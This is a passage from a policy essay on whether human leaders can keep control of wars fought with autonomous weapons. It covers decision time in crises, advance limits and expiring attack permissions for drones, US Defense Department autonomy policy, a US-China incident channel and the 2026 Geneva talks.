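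Kennedy had time during the Cuban Missile Crisis because events moved slowly in ways he didn't control. He learned of the missiles before the Soviets had them all ready, and ships take days to cross the Atlantic. But slow communication also did harm. An important letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Washington in full, and a message could be out of date by the time it arrived.

A nuclear alert leaves far less time. A missile between Russia and the United States flies for about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine close to the coast may need only 10 to 15. Assessing the alarm, sending an order and launching take up part of that time, so a president who wants to fire before the missiles land has perhaps ten minutes or fewer to decide. On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a research rocket from Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway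 had announced the launch, but the notice hadn't reached the operators. Officers activated the briefcase through which President Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear strike, then worked out within minutes that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came anywhere near an order. Even so, he had a few minutes to make a larger decision than the one Kennedy had six days to make. He also had Schelling's way out, since Russia's submarines would have survived an attack.

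The 2026 Iran campaign was much closer to Cuba than to a nuclear alert. The United States and Israel chose the day it began, so their leaders could deliberate beforehand for as long as they liked, although Trump's order for an overwhelming opening rushed the final target list. Once the bombing started, leaders could reconsider it on each of the next 38 days, until a ceasefire ended it. Each extra hour spent deciding whether to stop would have meant about 14 more targets struck, and each extra day about 340. That is serious additional destruction, but leaders would still have been able to make the decision.

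Stopping a war also depends on the enemy's ability to stop. The PLA's plan to bring down command networks would put that ability at risk. The strikes on Iran's command-and-control targets probably made it harder for Tehran to order its missile crews to stop firing, but they didn't prevent a ceasefire.

### Whether weeks are enough

The argument that leaders can still steer a war rests on this record. Campaigns last weeks or years because ships, soldiers and missile factories are slow, and nothing in Ukraine or Iran suggests that AI has changed this. Leaders choose the aims, decide which countries and kinds of target are off limits, and can change their minds even at the last moment, as Trump did when he cancelled strikes on Iran in June 2019.

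The first of three serious objections is that early losses can leave a government free to decide but without most of the options it would have wanted. A U.S. Naval Institute essay on the job of a future defence secretary argues that leadership in the first moments or hours of a hyperwar may make the difference between victory and defeat or stalemate. Suppose a country has six large warships near a strait and loses four of them in ten minutes. Its government then has weeks to decide what to do, but replacements from across an ocean need 12 days to arrive, and the enemy may hold the strait by then. The real choices are to accept the loss or to attack the enemy's mainland. This objection is strong wherever forces face each other at close range, and weak in a war like the one in Ukraine, where neither side can win or lose much in an afternoon.

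Delegation is the second problem. NATO's lists of cleared targets in the Kosovo war were a mild form of it. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower went further and authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. Leaders who decide in advance can't know the circumstances in which their decision will apply. Kennedy's advisers had made a sensible rule for responding to the loss of a spy plane, but when one was shot down over Cuba, he chose not to follow it.

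The third objection is that leaders see what the software shows them. The essay's fictional secretary wears a headset that streams data on the war in the Pacific. After 18 days she keeps it muted much of the time, looks at pictures of alpine meadows, and lets the battle-management software work. She still has to make a go-or-no-go decision that night, and she has three minutes with the general in Guam. A steering condition based only on time would count her as in control, because her orders are prompt and the forces obey them.

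The report that prompts a decision also has to be good enough to change the leader's mind when it should. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo was fast and well formatted. The list of options matters as much as the facts. In October 1962 the discussion began with different sizes of air strike, and the blockade became the main alternative only as the talks went on. Software that ranks plans by the damage they do per aircraft lost would put a blockade near the bottom, if it listed one at all. A current language model would probably suggest a blockade within seconds if someone asked for ways to avoid a war. But someone has to ask, and a leader with three minutes may read only the top of the list.

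### Limits that commanders set in advance

The most common remedy is to set limits, before launch, on where an autonomous weapon can operate, for how long and against what type of target. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that whoever uses such a weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Advance limits reduce that uncertainty. They also address the rows of the table where the government is too slow, because the decision is already built into the weapon.

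Each limit makes a force less effective in combat. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and can inspect a strip 200 metres wide searches about 6.7 square kilometres in 20 minutes, but a car from 20 km away can drive into the area during that time. With a limit of three minutes, only cars within 3 km could arrive unnoticed, and an officer can check for those. But the drone then searches only one square kilometre, so the force needs nearly seven times as many drones to cover the same ground. Limiting the targets to tanks protects the car completely, but it also prevents the drone from attacking enemy infantry who travel in vans.

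Geographical limits have been in use the longest. During the Korean War, American pilots had orders not to attack the Chinese bases from which the MiG-15s flew. The rule gave the enemy a sanctuary and the pilots resented it, but it helped to keep the war inside Korea. A government willing to lose pilots to keep such a limit can also accept losing drones.

Limits also have to keep working as the enemy adapts. A ban on attacks within 10 km of a border stays fairly reliable because the border doesn't move. Permission to attack "military vehicles" is less reliable because it depends on how the software recognises them, and the enemy will try to fool the software.

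### Command instead of control

Many governments and campaigners say people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object that the phrase assumes simple machines and a person who micromanages them. They argue that as robots become more autonomous, the human role moves from control to command. They propose "meaningful human command", modelled on how many Western armies claim to treat junior officers. The commander states the purpose, method and desired end state, sets the constraints and acceptable risk, and watches progress. Subordinates choose how to reach that end state.

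Setting aims and limits suits political leaders better than approving strikes, because it is already part of their work. It also slows operations only slightly, because no one has to wait for permission.

The weak point is the subordinate. If a unit is ordered to keep the enemy off a bridge until noon and refugees fill the bridge at ten o'clock, a lieutenant would see that the refugees change what the order requires, and would expect trouble for ignoring them. Software would need to have been trained to account for refugees, or to recognise that it cannot handle the situation and ask for guidance. Hepworth and colleagues consider whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, and for several of them they answer "yes and no", depending on the context.

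The proposal must also meet the steering condition. If the government changes its purpose, the new purpose has to reach the machines before they take irreversible action based on the old one. An army could test this by changing the commander's intent halfway through an exercise and measuring how long the last robot takes to act on the change.

### When the recall order can't get through

Jamming attacks the "transmit" step, and it is routine in Ukraine. American nuclear planners faced the same problem in the late 1950s. On an alert, their bombers would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a coded order to continue. This made an accidental war less likely, but an enemy might have stopped the attack by destroying the transmitters.

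Under a milder version of this rule, a drone's permission to attack would expire unless headquarters renewed it. Suppose the enemy can jam the link for three hours out of every twelve. If permission lasts two hours, the drone keeps attacking through the first two hours of jamming and loses the third, about 8% of its working time. If permission lasts half an hour, it loses two and a half hours, about 21%. In exchange, if a ceasefire order never reached the drone, it would still stop attacking within half an hour instead of two hours. A government could set a short period in a tense crisis and a long one in open war.

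Expiry works best if it applies only to permission to attack, so that a ship that has lost contact can still shoot down an incoming missile. The rule does not help with weapons that strike before the permission runs out, such as ballistic missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. An enemy may also try to forge a recall order, so the codes need as much protection as the weapons.

Drones without a modem, like some of the recovered V2Us, can't receive any order, but they have a clock and could be built to land when a time limit expires. Building in the limit costs almost nothing, but the army has to accept that some drones will land unused.

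### What American policy requires

US policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often say it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the latest revision, explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor contains that phrase.

The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires tests that give enough confidence that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or ask the operator. This sets a limit in advance, with a sensible default if the weapon cannot stay within it. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Those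 reviews slow down purchasing but not combat, so they have fewer drawbacks than the other remedies.

The exemptions matter more for escalation. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, though cyber attacks are among the fastest. Supervised defences don't need the senior review if they fire at objects, not people. For bases and crewed ships, this exemption applies only to local defence that intercepts urgent or massed attacks. The wording for uncrewed vessels is looser and covers weapons that select and engage objects "for defending" them. A lawyer could argue that shooting back at the enemy's ship defends one's own. On that reading, Blue's flotilla could acquire its dangerous rule, two missiles for every launch, without the review meant to catch such rules. The rest of the directive, including its testing requirements, would still apply.

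The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had ever had to go through the review.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June, but no new version seems to have become public by early December. The debate over what it should contain starts with definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing ones need only an update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a bigger change, which would treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. A system like Maven could then face the same scrutiny as a missile, which would address the problem of what leaders and officers see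 on their screens.

Other documents point towards less human involvement. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from being in the loop, where they approve actions, to being on the loop, where they supervise them. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine also raises the possibility of completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes the future, but an official who wanted to keep people in the loop is unlikely to have chosen that wording.

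The Pentagon is preparing the forces to carry this out. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new four-star command for unmanned forces should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and win "the cost exchange", though Congress may want something different. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon also wants AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That would leave the law and the government's own rules as the only limits on what a model may do in a weapon.

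### A line to Beijing

Washington and Moscow set up their first direct link in 1963, largely because messages had been slow during the Cuban crisis. It proved useful on 8 June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an intervention.

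In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel to China for incidents involving AI. It could do for uncrewed ships what Johnson's message did for aircraft. If an American patrol drone fired at a wave, an official could tell Beijing that the shot was an error before anyone ordered a reprisal. Such a call might take 20 minutes, which is far too long to affect the 40-second flotilla battle but well within the eight hours in which crewed warships approach.

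A crisis channel helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his counterpart, and China declined. The caller also has to know what happened, and an officer who is still working out why his own software fired has nothing useful to tell the other side. The channel would work better if each country's weapons recorded what triggered them to fire, in a form that people can read within minutes. Admitting a fault also tells a rival which sensors to fool, so governments may prefer to say nothing, at least the first time.

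### Two more years in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. An expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had praised the draft for capturing areas of growing agreement. In October, 163 states supported a resolution at the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations.

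The review conference that ended on 21 November didn't go that far. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Seven countries, including Brazil, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook at once. Brazil's ambassador said that "diplomats are very slow," AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

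A binding treaty might do less to help political leaders steer a war than its supporters hope. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Such rules would protect civilians and soldiers, but they would not prevent a battle between two uncrewed flotillas, because no people would be targeted and each side's weapons would seem predictable until they met the other's. To prevent one, governments would have to agree on something narrower, such as a ban on automatically firing back at the source of an attack. That would be hard to verify, because a ship that is allowed to retaliate on its own looks exactly like one that needs human permission. But the ban would be little disadvantage in combat unless the two sides were very close, so armed forces should find it easier to accept than a general ban.

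The experts' two years run until late 2028, about a year after the new American command is due to start work.
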